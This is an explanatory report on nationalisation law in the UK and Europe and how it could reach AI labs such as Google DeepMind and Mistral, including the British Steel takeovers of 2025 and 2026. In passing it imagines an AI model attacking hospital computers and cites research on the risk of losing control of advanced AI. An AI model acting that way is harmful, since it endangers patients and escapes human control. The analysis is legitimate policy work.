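# Nationalisation law in the United Kingdom and Europe, and how it would apply to AI labs

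## What nationalisation means in law and which AI labs it could reach

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its business into state ownership under legal authority. European governments have nationalised coal mines, railways, banks and steelworks, sometimes to carry out a political programme and sometimes because a firm the country relied on was about to fail. Britain's Labour government took over coal, electricity and the railways in the late 1940s, and France took over most of its large banks and a group of industrial companies in 1982. More recently, a few economists and AI researchers have discussed nationalising AI labs, the companies that develop large, general-purpose AI models. No European state has passed a law to do this, so a government that tried would have to use or copy the laws earlier governments wrote for steelmakers and banks.

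In its stricter legal sense, nationalisation requires ownership to pass to the state by force of law, whether or not the owner agrees. In everyday speech, people use the word for many forms of state ownership and management, including some in which no shares, assets or contracts change hands, according to *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

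Regulation does not meet the first requirement for nationalisation, a change of ownership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that AI developers should have to notify the government before their largest training runs, describe their security and hand over the results of safety tests. It also suggests that regulators might one day approve or refuse each run. A company under all of these duties would still belong to its shareholders, as would its profits.

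When a state buys shares by agreement, ownership changes, but nobody forces the seller to sell. This already happens with AI labs. In September 2026 the French lab Mistral sold new shares to a group of investors that included the Scaleup Europe Fund. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund as the European Commission's own.

A government can also take temporary control of a company by compulsion without changing who owns it. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday to give ministers power over the running of British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe, while the Chinese owner kept its shares. The state did not take ownership until 2026.

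### Taking the shares or taking the property

A state can take a company in two ways. To see the difference, suppose Marsh owns all the shares in Fenside Castings, which has a factory worth £10 million, owes a bank £6 million, and has a five-year contract to supply a shipyard.

In a share transfer the state takes the shares, so the company keeps its assets, contracts and debts under a new owner. After the transfer, Fenside still owns the factory, owes the bank £6 million and has to deliver castings to the shipyard. Marsh has lost shares worth about £4 million (leaving aside whatever the contract adds), and the state compensates Marsh. The state gets the whole company, including unwanted liabilities such as a pension deficit or a lawsuit that nobody has yet filed.

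In a property transfer the state takes chosen assets, rights and liabilities from the company and leaves the rest with the company. It might move Fenside's factory and shipyard contract into a new state company and leave the debt behind. Marsh would still own Fenside, but Fenside would have only a claim for compensation and a £6 million debt. If the state pays £10 million, Fenside repays the bank and £4 million is left for Marsh, the same result as before. If the state pays only £5 million, Marsh gets nothing and the bank loses £1 million. The choice of method therefore matters most when the payment is low, because underpayment for property can reach the lenders, while underpayment for shares falls on the shareholder alone.

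Contracts complicate a property transfer. Fenside could not ordinarily pass its obligations to another company without the shipyard's consent, so the nationalising law has to override that rule. A share transfer avoids this problem because the shipyard's contract is still with Fenside. But many commercial contracts let one side end the contract if the other's ownership changes, and the law may have to disable those clauses as well. Employees also keep the same employer after a share transfer, whereas a property transfer needs a legal way to move them to the new one. In Britain, this may be the 2006 regulations that protect staff when a business is transferred.

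Both methods depend on vesting, which is when ownership passes to the state by force of law. In a normal sale, Marsh would sign a transfer form. In a nationalisation, the law sets a time from which the shares or the factory belong to the state, even if Marsh signs nothing and refuses to hand over the keys. In Britain, vesting often happens before anyone has settled the price.

### The layers of law

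The United Kingdom has no written constitution that stands above Parliament. An Act can therefore transfer assets without their owner's consent, or cancel and rewrite contracts, and no British court can strike it down on human-rights grounds. The Institute for Government explains that under the Human Rights Act 1998 a court can at most declare the Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which leaves it in force. Ministers then come under pressure to change the Act, and if they do nothing, the owner can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

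Ministers have less freedom than Parliament. An Act passed in a hurry tends to leave much of the detail to later ministerial orders, including which assets to take, when to take them and on what terms to pay for them. Courts can quash an order that is irrational, procedurally unfair or outside the powers in the Act. An owner challenging a British takeover in the domestic courts is therefore likely to do better against the order than against the Act.

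Most other European countries put a written constitution above the legislature. The French Constitutional Council can block a nationalisation bill before it becomes law, as it did in January 1982 because the payment terms were inadequate. Germany's constitution allows the state to expropriate only under a statute that also sets out the compensation, so owners there have a domestic remedy that British owners lack.

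The European Convention on Human Rights applies to the United Kingdom and to EU members. Article 1 of its Protocol No. 1 protects the property of companies as well as people. The European Court of Human Rights has its own tests for whether a taking was lawful and fair. It can find a violation and order a state to pay compensation, but it cannot annul a statute. Switzerland, where several American labs have research offices, has never ratified that protocol.

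EU member states must also comply with EU law. The treaties let each country decide how much of its economy the state should own, but they restrict subsidies and discrimination against investors from other member states. A national court must set aside a national law that conflicts with the treaties. A French government taking over Mistral would therefore have to comply with EU law as well as its own constitution and the Convention, while a British government taking over a lab in London would, since Brexit, have to comply with the Convention but not EU law.

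### Which labs are within reach

A nationalising law has to name companies, shares or property. "Google DeepMind" is the name of a research organisation, not a company. Google formed it in 2023 from its Google Brain team and DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. When the British science ministry (DSIT) signed a cooperation agreement with the lab, the other party was an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, 2025).

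Alphabet, Google's American parent, controls the British company DeepMind Technologies Limited through a second English company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, DeepMind Holdings owned the whole company at the end of that year and Alphabet was the ultimate controlling party. The public register, Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, lists DeepMind Holdings as the controlling party, with at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint the directors. Until November 2019, the register listed Alphabet instead. According to the unofficial copy in CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, the company's annual confirmation to the register in September 2025 contained no updates.

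Parliament could nationalise DeepMind Technologies by taking its entire share capital, which is one share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny. The company had a turnover of £1,325 million in 2024, all from research and development for the rest of the Alphabet group, but it had no employees of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ the people who work for it, and charged it about £1,012 million for them that year. Its only physical assets were furniture and fittings worth £176,000. Most of its £687 million in total assets was money that other Alphabet companies owed it.

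The accounts also don't establish who owns the model weights, the numbers set by training that make an AI model work. DeepMind records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so no model appears among its assets, and a company that does research under contract often hands the results to its customer. Transferring this one share might therefore give the state much less than the DeepMind name suggests, though this is an inference from the accounts and not a court ruling. Parliament could also include DeepMind Holdings, or any British company that employs the researchers, but these would still be only part of an American group.

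Mistral is a simpler case because it is a French company with no foreign parent, but a harder one because its shares are spread widely. Its legal form is an SAS, a flexible type of joint-stock company. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion and became the main shareholder with 11% (École Polytechnique, 2025). A year later, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. The new investors' shares therefore came to at most about a seventh of the company. Samsung led the round, alongside the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity.

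The announcement gave no percentages, so the present size of ASML's holding is not public. In a share transfer, France would take shares from Korean, Dutch and American companies, an EU-backed fund, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, which became a shareholder in 2026. It would also take shares from Bpifrance, the French state's own investment bank.

For Europe's smaller developers, such as Black Forest Labs in Freiburg and Stability AI in London, both known for image generators, the analysis also starts with where the company that owns the models is registered and who owns that company. Ownership can change quickly. Silo AI, a Finnish lab, has belonged to the American chip designer AMD since 2024, which puts it in much the same position as DeepMind.

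OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with offices in London, Dublin and other European cities. A European state could nationalise a local subsidiary, and would get its leases, employment contracts and perhaps some customer contracts. The state could not take the parent company, or any weights or data centres in the United States.

### The argument over public ownership

The case for taking over AI companies has mostly come from outside Europe. In May 2026 two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, argued in Singapore's *Business Times* for nationalising parts of the industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their reasoning, then disagrees with it. The economists argue that advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, and that states already keep nuclear technology, which carries a comparable risk, under their own control. They also argue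 that a few firms are gaining economic power that they could turn into political power. Finally, they argue that the public has a claim to a share of the returns, perhaps as a dividend, because public money paid for much of the early research and the public produced the data.

Another argument for nationalisation is that a government that owned its national lab could commit it to an international project. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership with heavily secured facilities, because this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to big technology companies or single states. The proposal does not depend on compulsory purchase. The argument is weak for Britain because DeepMind already belongs to an American group, and taking it away from Alphabet could as easily remove it from an American-led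 project as bring it in.

Khanna's main objection is that AI, unlike uranium, consists of code and know-how that have already spread across universities, public repositories and borders, so a state can no longer confine it. This is a good argument against nationalising AI in general, and it has some force against taking over Mistral, which publishes models for others to download. It is weaker against a lab that keeps its best weights secret, and Khanna accepts that the case for state ownership is strongest for the most capable models. Khanna still expects that civil servants would make the labs slower and their models less capable, though people who want a takeover for safety reasons may not mind slower labs.

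Barnett and Scher (2025), who fear AI more than Khanna does, raise a more serious objection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares several futures, including one in which the US government races to build advanced AI itself. They rate the risk of misuse as low in that future, because the government would control safeguards centrally and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and as high if private development continues as now. But they rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher under the government project. They prefer an internationally agreed halt. The ratings are their own judgments and concern a superpower racing for dominance. A British or French takeover would start from a much weaker position, so the arms-race objection may carry less weight there, but the worry about who controls the lab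 afterwards applies to any state.

Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) covered US officials' interest in a public stake in AI. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked Republicans for giving the federal government shares in private companies after years of denouncing socialism. Buying a stake that a company agrees to sell is not nationalisation in the legal sense.

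No European government appears to have proposed nationalising an AI lab as of early December 2026, although a motion in a national parliament may have gone unnoticed. Governments have preferred to buy shares, as in Mistral's case, or to ask for cooperation. Google DeepMind, for example, has an agreement with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under which it is to give Britain's AI Security Institute priority access to its most advanced models. The agreement runs for 36 months, involves no money, and is not legally binding.

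## What British ministers can do to a company without a new Act

If Google DeepMind stopped honouring its voluntary agreement with the British government, ministers would need a legal power to make it comply. Several Acts already give ministers power over companies and their property, and in wartime they may also have an older power that does not come from Parliament. Only the law on takeovers singles out AI, and it applies only to acquisitions.

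### Takeovers that threaten national security

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers examine, block or undo a deal if they reasonably suspect that it creates a risk to national security. The Act applies to British as well as foreign buyers, as the law firm Michelmores explains in *National Security Investment Act 2021*. HCR Law's *National Security Investment Act flowchart* (2024) lists AI among 17 sensitive sectors. In those sectors, anyone taking more than 25% of a company's shares or votes generally has to notify the government first, and a purchase completed without approval is void.

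Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers can act only on a "trigger event", which happens when someone gains control of a company or an asset. For a company, the thresholds are more than 25%, more than 50%, and 75% or more of the shares or votes. A smaller stake also counts if it lets the holder block shareholder resolutions or materially influence the company's policy. The assets covered include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software, so they very probably include model weights. Weights stored abroad could also count if the owner uses them to supply services to people in the United Kingdom.

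After calling in a deal, ministers have 30 working days to assess it, another 45 if they need them, and longer if the buyer agrees. Meanwhile, they can make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would defeat the review, such as moving technology out of the company. To make a final order, a minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can require people to do or not do particular things, and can appoint someone to run or supervise the business. It lasts until ministers revoke it or until its end date, if it has one. It can also cover conduct abroad by anyone who does business in the United Kingdom, as Google does. Ministers may, but need not, give a company financial help after a final order if the Treasury consents.

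These orders can force an owner to sell a whole business. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor plant in Newport, Wales, that it had taken over the year before. Nexperia sold the plant to an American company, not to the British state. The Act's wording might allow ministers to order a sale to a state-owned buyer, but they would have to justify that as necessary and proportionate, and the state would still have to buy the business.

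Ministers cannot use the Act on DeepMind for now because its ownership is not changing. The Act covers only events from 12 November 2020 onwards, and Google bought the lab years earlier. For later events, ministers normally have to act within six months of learning about the deal and within five years of the deal itself. They could consider a future sale, and perhaps a reorganisation, since Michelmores notes that the Act also covers transfers inside a corporate group. If Alphabet moved DeepMind Technologies, or rights over its weights, to another Alphabet company, ministers might be able to call in the transfer. But the risk has to come from the transfer, so a minister who thought the lab's models were dangerous whoever owned them could not use an internal share transfer as grounds for taking control.

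An older law, the Industry Act 1975, came closer to nationalisation. As passed, it let ministers stop a foreign buyer from gaining control of an important British manufacturer, or take the shares or assets into public ownership through a vesting order. *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize "public interest" directions* (Marshall, Reilly and Evans, 2025) reports that the government still holds the power to prevent such a change of control. It does not mention vesting orders, and it is uncertain whether that part of the Act is still in force. The Act would probably make little difference to an AI lab, because a software developer is hard to describe as a manufacturer and DeepMind has been under foreign control for over a decade.

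### Emergency regulations

Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without a company's agreement and without asking Parliament first. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare counts only if it takes a form listed in the Act, such as loss of life, damage to property, or disruption to energy, communications, transport or health services.

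The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be urgently needed, suited to dealing with the emergency, and proportionate to it. If existing law would work without serious delay, ministers should use that instead.

If an AI model running in a British data centre were breaking into hospital computers and shutting them down, that would fit the definition of an emergency, and regulations could order the operator to switch the model off or let officials seize the servers. A fear that a lab will build something dangerous in five years would not fit, because the emergency would not be "about to occur". The argument that a few AI companies have too much economic power would not fit either.

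Once the conditions are met, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, with a few exceptions such as changing the Human Rights Act, introducing conscription or banning strikes. The Civil Contingencies Act lists examples, including requisitioning or confiscating property "with or without compensation". The list is not exhaustive, so regulations could presumably also order a lab to hand over a copy of its weights. Unlike an Act, emergency regulations count as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act, so a court can quash them if they breach Convention rights. Regulations that took a company without paying for it would clearly be open to challenge on that ground.

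The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new regulations, which also need approval. Anything done under the old regulations before they lapse still stands, so on a literal reading, ministers could transfer a lab's shares to the state on the tenth day and keep them after the thirtieth. The strongest argument against that reading is the proportionality test, because a government that needed control of some servers for a month would struggle to justify owning the company permanently.

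No court has had to decide the point. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) states that no government has ever used these powers. It calls them a last resort and, at most, a temporary solution. During the Covid pandemic, ministers relied on other legislation. The public inquiry into the pandemic has since recommended reviewing whether the 2004 powers could be used at the start of a serious emergency, until Parliament passes more specific legislation. The Cabinet Office asked for views on this between July and October 2026, so the rules may change.

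### Using a lab's patents

Under the *Patents Act 1977*, a government department can use a patented invention in the United Kingdom without the owner's permission if the use is "for the services of the Crown", meaning broadly for government purposes. It can also authorise a contractor to use the invention for those purposes. The owner keeps the patent and usually gets paid, on terms the two sides agree or a court sets. If the owner could have supplied the product itself, the department must also compensate it for the profit it lost by not getting the contract. The government pays nothing for using an invention that it had already recorded or tried independently before the patent's priority date, usually the date of the first application.

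The department must give its authorisation in writing, and the courts have disagreed about how specific it must be. In *IPCom v Vodafone*, the High Court decided in 2020 that authorising the acts was enough, even if nobody had the patent in mind, but the Court of Appeal rejected that a year later. According to the official patent manual's page on *Section 55*, the appeal judge preferred the view that the authorisation must either be express or cover acts that necessarily infringe the patent. A vague letter telling a contractor to build a government AI model might therefore not protect the contractor from being sued.

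If DeepMind patented a cheaper way of training models, a department could use the method and pay for it. The department could already read how the method worked in the published patent application, but it would still lack the weights DeepMind had produced with it, because they are a confidential file and not a patented invention. The Act overrides some licence terms that restrict the use of documents or information about the invention, but it does not authorise anyone to disclose those documents in breach of such terms, and it does not change the general law of confidentiality. During an emergency declared with the approval of both Houses, the department could use patents for much wider purposes, including promoting industrial productivity. Even then, the power covers only patented inventions, so it would not oblige a lab to hand over its trade secrets.

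### Taking property in war

The royal prerogative is what remains of the monarch's old power to act without Parliament, and ministers now exercise most of it. It includes some power to take property to defend the country in war. *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited* (1920) concerned whether the government has to pay for property it takes for this purpose.

In May 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's hotel in London. The hotel's receiver handed it over under protest, and its owners later claimed rent, including about £13,520 for the first nine months. The government offered to pay what an official commission thought fair, but denied that it legally owed anything.

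The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the hotel. Lord Dunedin, one of the judges, said a search of the records had found no proven case of the Crown taking land under the prerogative without either an agreement or a statute. More importantly, the Defence Act 1842 already allowed the Crown to take land in wartime and required it to pay. When a statute regulates something ministers could do under the prerogative, they have to follow the statute. Otherwise they could ignore any condition Parliament had set. A 1914 Act had allowed wartime regulations to suspend "restrictions" on taking land, but Dunedin did not think the duty to pay was one.

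The same reasoning could limit what ministers do to an AI lab in a war. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers war and the requisition of property, so a court might hold that ministers must use it and accept its time limits. Ministers could reply that Parliament did not mean the Act to replace the prerogative. No court has settled this, and the hotel case concerned the use of a building, not the ownership of a company.

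The prerogative may also allow the government to destroy property. In 1942, the day before Japanese troops occupied Rangoon, British forces destroyed nearby oil installations to keep the enemy from using them. In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords held that the government had to compensate owners for this kind of deliberate destruction, though not for damage done in battle. The court was ruling on a preliminary point of law and did not award a specific sum, because the companies had yet to prove their losses.

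They never got the chance, because the government brought in a bill to cancel the claims. The Burmah Oil group was claiming over £31 million before interest. In the Commons debate on UK Parliament's *War Damage Bill*, the Treasury minister Niall MacDermot argued that the group had already received £4.75 million towards rebuilding, and that its shareholders should not come ahead of war widows on limited pensions. He answered the complaint that the bill changed the law retrospectively by saying that the previous government had warned the companies in writing that it would legislate if they won. That is a weak defence, since the warning only told the companies in advance that winning in court would not help them.

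The resulting *War Damage Act 1965* removed any common-law (judge-made) right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in war or when war is imminent. It applied to past and future cases. If the government wiped a lab's weights to keep them from an invading army, the owner would have no common-law claim to compensation. But the Act does not mention taking possession, so if the government occupied and used the lab's data centre, the owner could still rely on the hotel case.

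### Control without ownership

The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 gives ministers the most power to run a private company, but it applies only to steelmakers. Parliament passed it in a single day, as negotiations with British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, were failing and the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe were at risk of closing. Ministers can use the Act when a steelmaker's assets in England are no longer in use, or might stop being used, and they consider it in the public interest to keep those assets in use.

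Ministers first give the company directions, which can cover almost any management decision needed for the continued and safe use of the assets. The company might have to sign contracts, appoint directors, pay suppliers or hold off from insolvency proceedings. According to the official notes to the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, it might also have to cancel or change existing contracts.

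If the company disobeys, or ministers think it might, they can take control of the assets themselves. Officials can enter the site by force, stop the company from selling equipment, and do anything the company or its directors could do to keep the plant running. The law treats what they do as the company's own acts. Ministers can recover their costs from the company or from other companies in its group. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers can set up a compensation scheme but don't have to. The powers have no expiry date. Marshall and colleagues report that within days of the Act passing, the government had announced two new executives at British Steel and secured raw materials for the furnaces.

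None of this made the state the owner; that took a separate Act in 2026. If ministers had the same powers over Fenside Castings, the imaginary company in the previous section, Marsh would still own the shares and could sell them or receive any dividends. Ministers could keep the factory running but could not sell it and keep the money. Marshall and colleagues think ministers could direct a steelmaker to transfer assets if their continued and safe use required it, but the Act that gives them these powers does not itself transfer any. Dutch and German law also allow ministers to control some companies in an emergency without buying them.

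Parliament could pass a similar Act for AI, but copying the steel Act would not work well. Directions to DeepMind Technologies would not reach the researchers, because other Alphabet companies employ them. Under the steel Act, those companies would commit an offence only if they deliberately obstructed the directions. An AI Act would need to put duties directly on whichever companies employ the staff and hold the weights. It would also need a different purpose, because the steel Act is meant to keep equipment in use, while ministers might want a lab to stop training a model.

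In March 2026 the AI minister said that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, and that its AI testing body did not need more legal powers (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). Parliament can act quickly, as it did when it passed the steel Act in one Saturday. But a lab could copy its weights abroad and delete the originals before the vote, while Jingye could not have moved a blast furnace out of Scunthorpe in that time.

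Ministers have no reliable power to take permanent state ownership of an AI lab's shares or property. The Banking Act 2009 gives them that power over failing banks, but not over technology companies. Emergency regulations might achieve it on a literal reading of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but only in a real emergency and with a serious risk that a court would quash them. To take lasting ownership without the owner's consent, a government would need a new Act that provides for the transfer and for compensation.

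## How an Act of Parliament takes over a company: British Steel, 2026

Parliament passed an Act of this kind for the steel industry in 2026. The government introduced the bill in the Commons on 14 May. MPs finished their first round of debates on 9 June, and the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 14 July. According to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), the bill became law on 15 July. By the next day, ministers had used it to take the business of British Steel, which the Chinese company Jingye had bought in 2020, into state ownership.

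The Act lets a minister, the Secretary of State, make regulations that name a steel company and transfer its shares or property. The Act did not transfer anything by itself. Older Acts often named the companies and made the transfer themselves. The Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977, for example, listed the shipbuilders and provided that their shares would pass to a new public corporation, British Shipbuilders, on a vesting date.

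### Why the Act does not name British Steel

A bill that named British Steel might have been a hybrid bill, which is a public bill that treats one private interest differently from others of the same kind. Officials called examiners check whether a bill is hybrid. If it is, the government has to notify the people affected, who can petition against it, as they could not with an ordinary public bill. A committee of MPs hears their case before the bill goes any further, and the Lords can then hold hearings too. The hybrid bill for the first stretch of the HS2 railway took more than three years. A bill about one company would affect far fewer people, but even a few extra months would have been expensive for a steelmaker running at a loss.

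The Labour government of the 1970s had this problem when it tried to nationalise aircraft makers and shipbuilders. Its bill named the companies but also set conditions they had to meet. In May 1976 a Conservative backbencher, Robin Maxwell-Hyslop, argued that Marathon, which built oil rigs at Clydebank, met the conditions but was not on the list. The bill therefore seemed to treat Marathon differently from its competitors, and the Speaker ruled that the bill was, on the face of it, hybrid. The government asked the Commons to carry on without the hybrid procedure and won by one vote. The Lords kept resisting the takeover of ship-repair firms, and the bill became law only in March 1977, after the government dropped those firms from it.

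A bill can avoid this if it describes a whole class of companies and treats every member alike. The 2026 bill covered all steel companies, and ministers then named British Steel in the regulations. But the description has to suit the bill's purpose. A bill on AI could reasonably cover every company that develops large, general-purpose models. A bill covering only AI labs with head offices near King's Cross station would obviously be aimed at Google DeepMind, and the examiners would probably treat it as hybrid. This would delay the bill but would not make the Act invalid, because British courts don't examine whether Parliament followed its own procedures.

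### Which companies ministers can take, and when

Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026) gives the Welsh government's clause-by-clause account of the bill as introduced. The bill applied to any "steel undertaking", meaning a business that makes or processes steel, or makes or processes iron solely for steelmaking. Steel does not have to be its main activity. The 2025 Act that let ministers run the Scunthorpe plant covered only businesses that make steel, so adding "processing" brought in many more. The Welsh government said firms in Wales that process steel or build things from it might count. Fenside Castings, the imaginary company from earlier sections, would count if it cast steel.

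Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* reports that an MP asked in the Commons whether a business with only 1% of its operations in iron or steel could be nationalised. It also reports that the opposition in the Lords proposed limiting the bill to businesses predominantly in steel, arguing that a diversified company with a small steel operation should not have to wonder whether the state might take it over. The government kept its original wording.

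A minister can use the transfer powers only if he or she considers this necessary in the public interest. The bill gave three examples of the public interest: defence and national security, the country's critical infrastructure, and support for the economy of the United Kingdom or any part of it. A minister could also rely on other grounds. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* includes a proposal by two Conservative peers, Lord Sharpe of Epsom and Lord Hunt of Wirral, to make the three examples a complete list by replacing "includes (but is not limited to)" with "means". This would still have left ministers wide discretion, because supporting the economy of any part of the country is a very broad purpose.

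The critics' case is stronger when the definition and the public interest test are read together. On a literal reading, a minister could take over a company that processes a little steel because doing so would help one town's economy. The company could ask a court to quash the regulations. Since the test is what the minister considers necessary, the court would mainly ask whether a reasonable minister could have reached that view on the evidence, and would not decide for itself whether the takeover was necessary.

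The powers to take shares and property expire after two years, in July 2028, unless ministers extend them with Parliament's approval. MPs rejected an attempt to remove the power to extend them by 266 votes to 81, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). The Lords then limited each extension to two years, so ministers have to return to Parliament regularly to keep the powers, as the minister Chris McDonald told MPs in the debate on the Lords' changes (Westminster Brief has the text). The expiry date applies only to the first transfer out of private ownership, so ministers could still sell a nationalised steelmaker after that date.

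The Lords also added a duty for ministers to consider the likely costs before using either power. Westminster Brief reports that Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, had worried that Parliament might be signing a blank cheque, although he accepted that ministers might need to act quickly once they had decided to nationalise a company. His amendment would have made ministers consider the effect on the public finances. The duty that Parliament passed doesn't limit what they can spend. The bill also allowed ministers to give financial help to anyone in connection with a takeover. It required a report to the Commons on that help only every 12 months, so MPs would learn about some of the spending after it had happened.

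### The two transfer powers

With the share power, ministers can transfer a steel company's securities to the Secretary of State, to a nominee, or to a company that the Secretary of State wholly owns. In the bill, securities included shares, warrants (which give their holders the right to buy shares later), and bonds and other instruments that record a debt. When the state took Marsh's shares in the earlier example, Fenside still owed its bank £6 million. If Fenside had borrowed the money by issuing bonds, ministers could have taken the bonds too, and Fenside would then have owed the £6 million to the state. Taking the warrants would stop anyone from using them to become a shareholder after the takeover. The regulations can also remove directors and senior managers, appoint new ones, and change or end their service contracts.

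The property power lets ministers take all or some of a company's property, rights and liabilities. They can do so even if a contract or law would normally require somebody's consent to the transfer. The regulations can also free the property from trusts and other claims. If Fenside's bank had a mortgage on the factory, the state could take the factory without the mortgage, and the bank would have to seek its money from Fenside or the compensation scheme.

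The bill dealt with the practical problems of splitting a business from its company. Staff can move to the new owner without a break in employment. Licences and permits continue to apply to whatever the state has taken, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Ministers can also rename both companies, so they could give the name British Steel to the state's new company and a different name to the old one. If any of the property is abroad, the old company must help make the transfer effective there.

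The regulations can even create new debts. Suppose the state's new company takes Fenside's factory and so many of its liabilities that it needs £3 million from the government to survive. The regulations could make the old Fenside owe the new company that money. Marsh could then lose the factory and still own a company with a new debt to the state. Whether this was fair would depend on how much the state paid for the factory, and Marsh could challenge the terms in court.

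After a takeover, ministers can make further regulations to take assets they left behind, transfer the business to another owner, or give it back, so they don't need a new Act to return a steelmaker to private ownership. They can also take the shares first and then move selected property out of the company. This could help a government that wants control quickly but needs time to decide how to reorganise the business.

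### Keeping the business running

A company in a larger group often depends on the group's other companies. Suppose another of Marsh's companies runs Fenside's payroll and owns the design software Fenside uses. If the state took only Fenside, the staff might go unpaid, and the engineers could lose access to their designs.

The bill prevented this with "continuity obligations". After a share transfer, the former group companies must provide the services and facilities the business needs to operate effectively, in return for a reasonable payment. After a property transfer, the old company has the same duty towards the new owner. The duty continues even if the company providing the services and facilities becomes insolvent. Ministers can specify what the company must provide and on what terms, and can end the duty by notice. The regulations can also cancel or rewrite a steelmaker's contracts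 with others, but must provide for a reasonable payment.

Ministers can also take assets from some people and companies connected with the steelmaker, but only during or after a takeover of the steelmaker itself, and only if they consider it necessary in the public interest. They could use this power, for example, if a sister company owned important equipment, or if the steelmaker had moved its own equipment there to keep it from the state.

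Customers and suppliers may also try to leave. The transfer regulations can prevent a nationalisation from triggering contract terms that would let them withdraw. The regulations can also suspend the other side's rights to end a contract, and some of the duties in the steelmaker's contracts, for up to seven business days after ministers present the regulations to Parliament, so that the transfer itself doesn't put the company in breach.

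The bill also covered deals made before the takeover. Ministers could ask a court for an order if a steelmaker, or certain people connected with it, had made a "detrimental transaction" during a set period. If Marsh had sold Fenside's best machine to a relative for £1, a court might be able to make an order, but only if someone discovered the sale and the court found it detrimental. Regulations on enforcing the transfer could not create fines or criminal offences. The bill repealed the 2025 Act. If Parliament passed that clause unchanged, ministers lost their power to direct privately owned steelmakers when the new Act took effect.

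### The transfer of 15 and 16 July

According to UK Parliament's *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* (2026), ministers signed the regulations on 15 July, the day the Act became law. The regulations took effect on 16 July, and ministers "laid" them (formally presented them to both Houses) later that day. Ministers normally have to lay regulations before they take effect, but the Statutory Instruments Act 1946 allows an exception when it is essential to act sooner, provided that they notify both Houses and explain why.

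A business minister, Blair McDougall, apologised to MPs that day, according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026). He said the government had chosen to make the transfer outside working hours because it was commercially and diplomatically sensitive, and to keep the plant operating. A transfer at night gives the old owner and its trading partners little chance to disrupt the business while control changes hands. But Jingye had known for two months that a takeover was possible, so the government kept only the exact time secret. That much warning was reasonable for a steelworks but would not be for an AI lab that could use the time to copy its weights abroad.

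McDougall did not explain why ministers took British Steel's property rather than its shares. They probably did so, despite the extra work, because a property transfer let them leave unwanted debts and claims with the old company. How much they left behind depends on the terms of the regulations.

According to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), ministers had made only two sets of regulations under the Act by early September. One transferred British Steel's property and the other changed the law to help the transfer work, but neither transferred the company's shares. McDougall told MPs that British Steel was "now owned by the people", but strictly speaking this was true only of the business, because the company that had owned it had not changed hands.

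The transfer regulations followed the negative procedure. They did not need a vote, but either House could annul them until the objection period ended on 26 October. This procedure gives Parliament little control in practice, and the Commons last annulled regulations in 1979. Under the 1946 Act, annulment does not undo what regulations have already done, so a vote to annul them might still have left British Steel's property with the state.

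Opponents of the government had tried to change this while the bill was in Parliament. Westminster Brief reports that they proposed requiring both Houses to approve any regulations transferring shares or property. MPs also voted down a proposal to make ministers consult a committee of steel users, workers' representatives and local councils before deciding that a takeover was in the public interest (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers accepted stricter scrutiny of the regulations on continuity obligations and enforcement. Parliament therefore has more say over some of the rules for running a nationalised steelmaker than over the decision to nationalise it.

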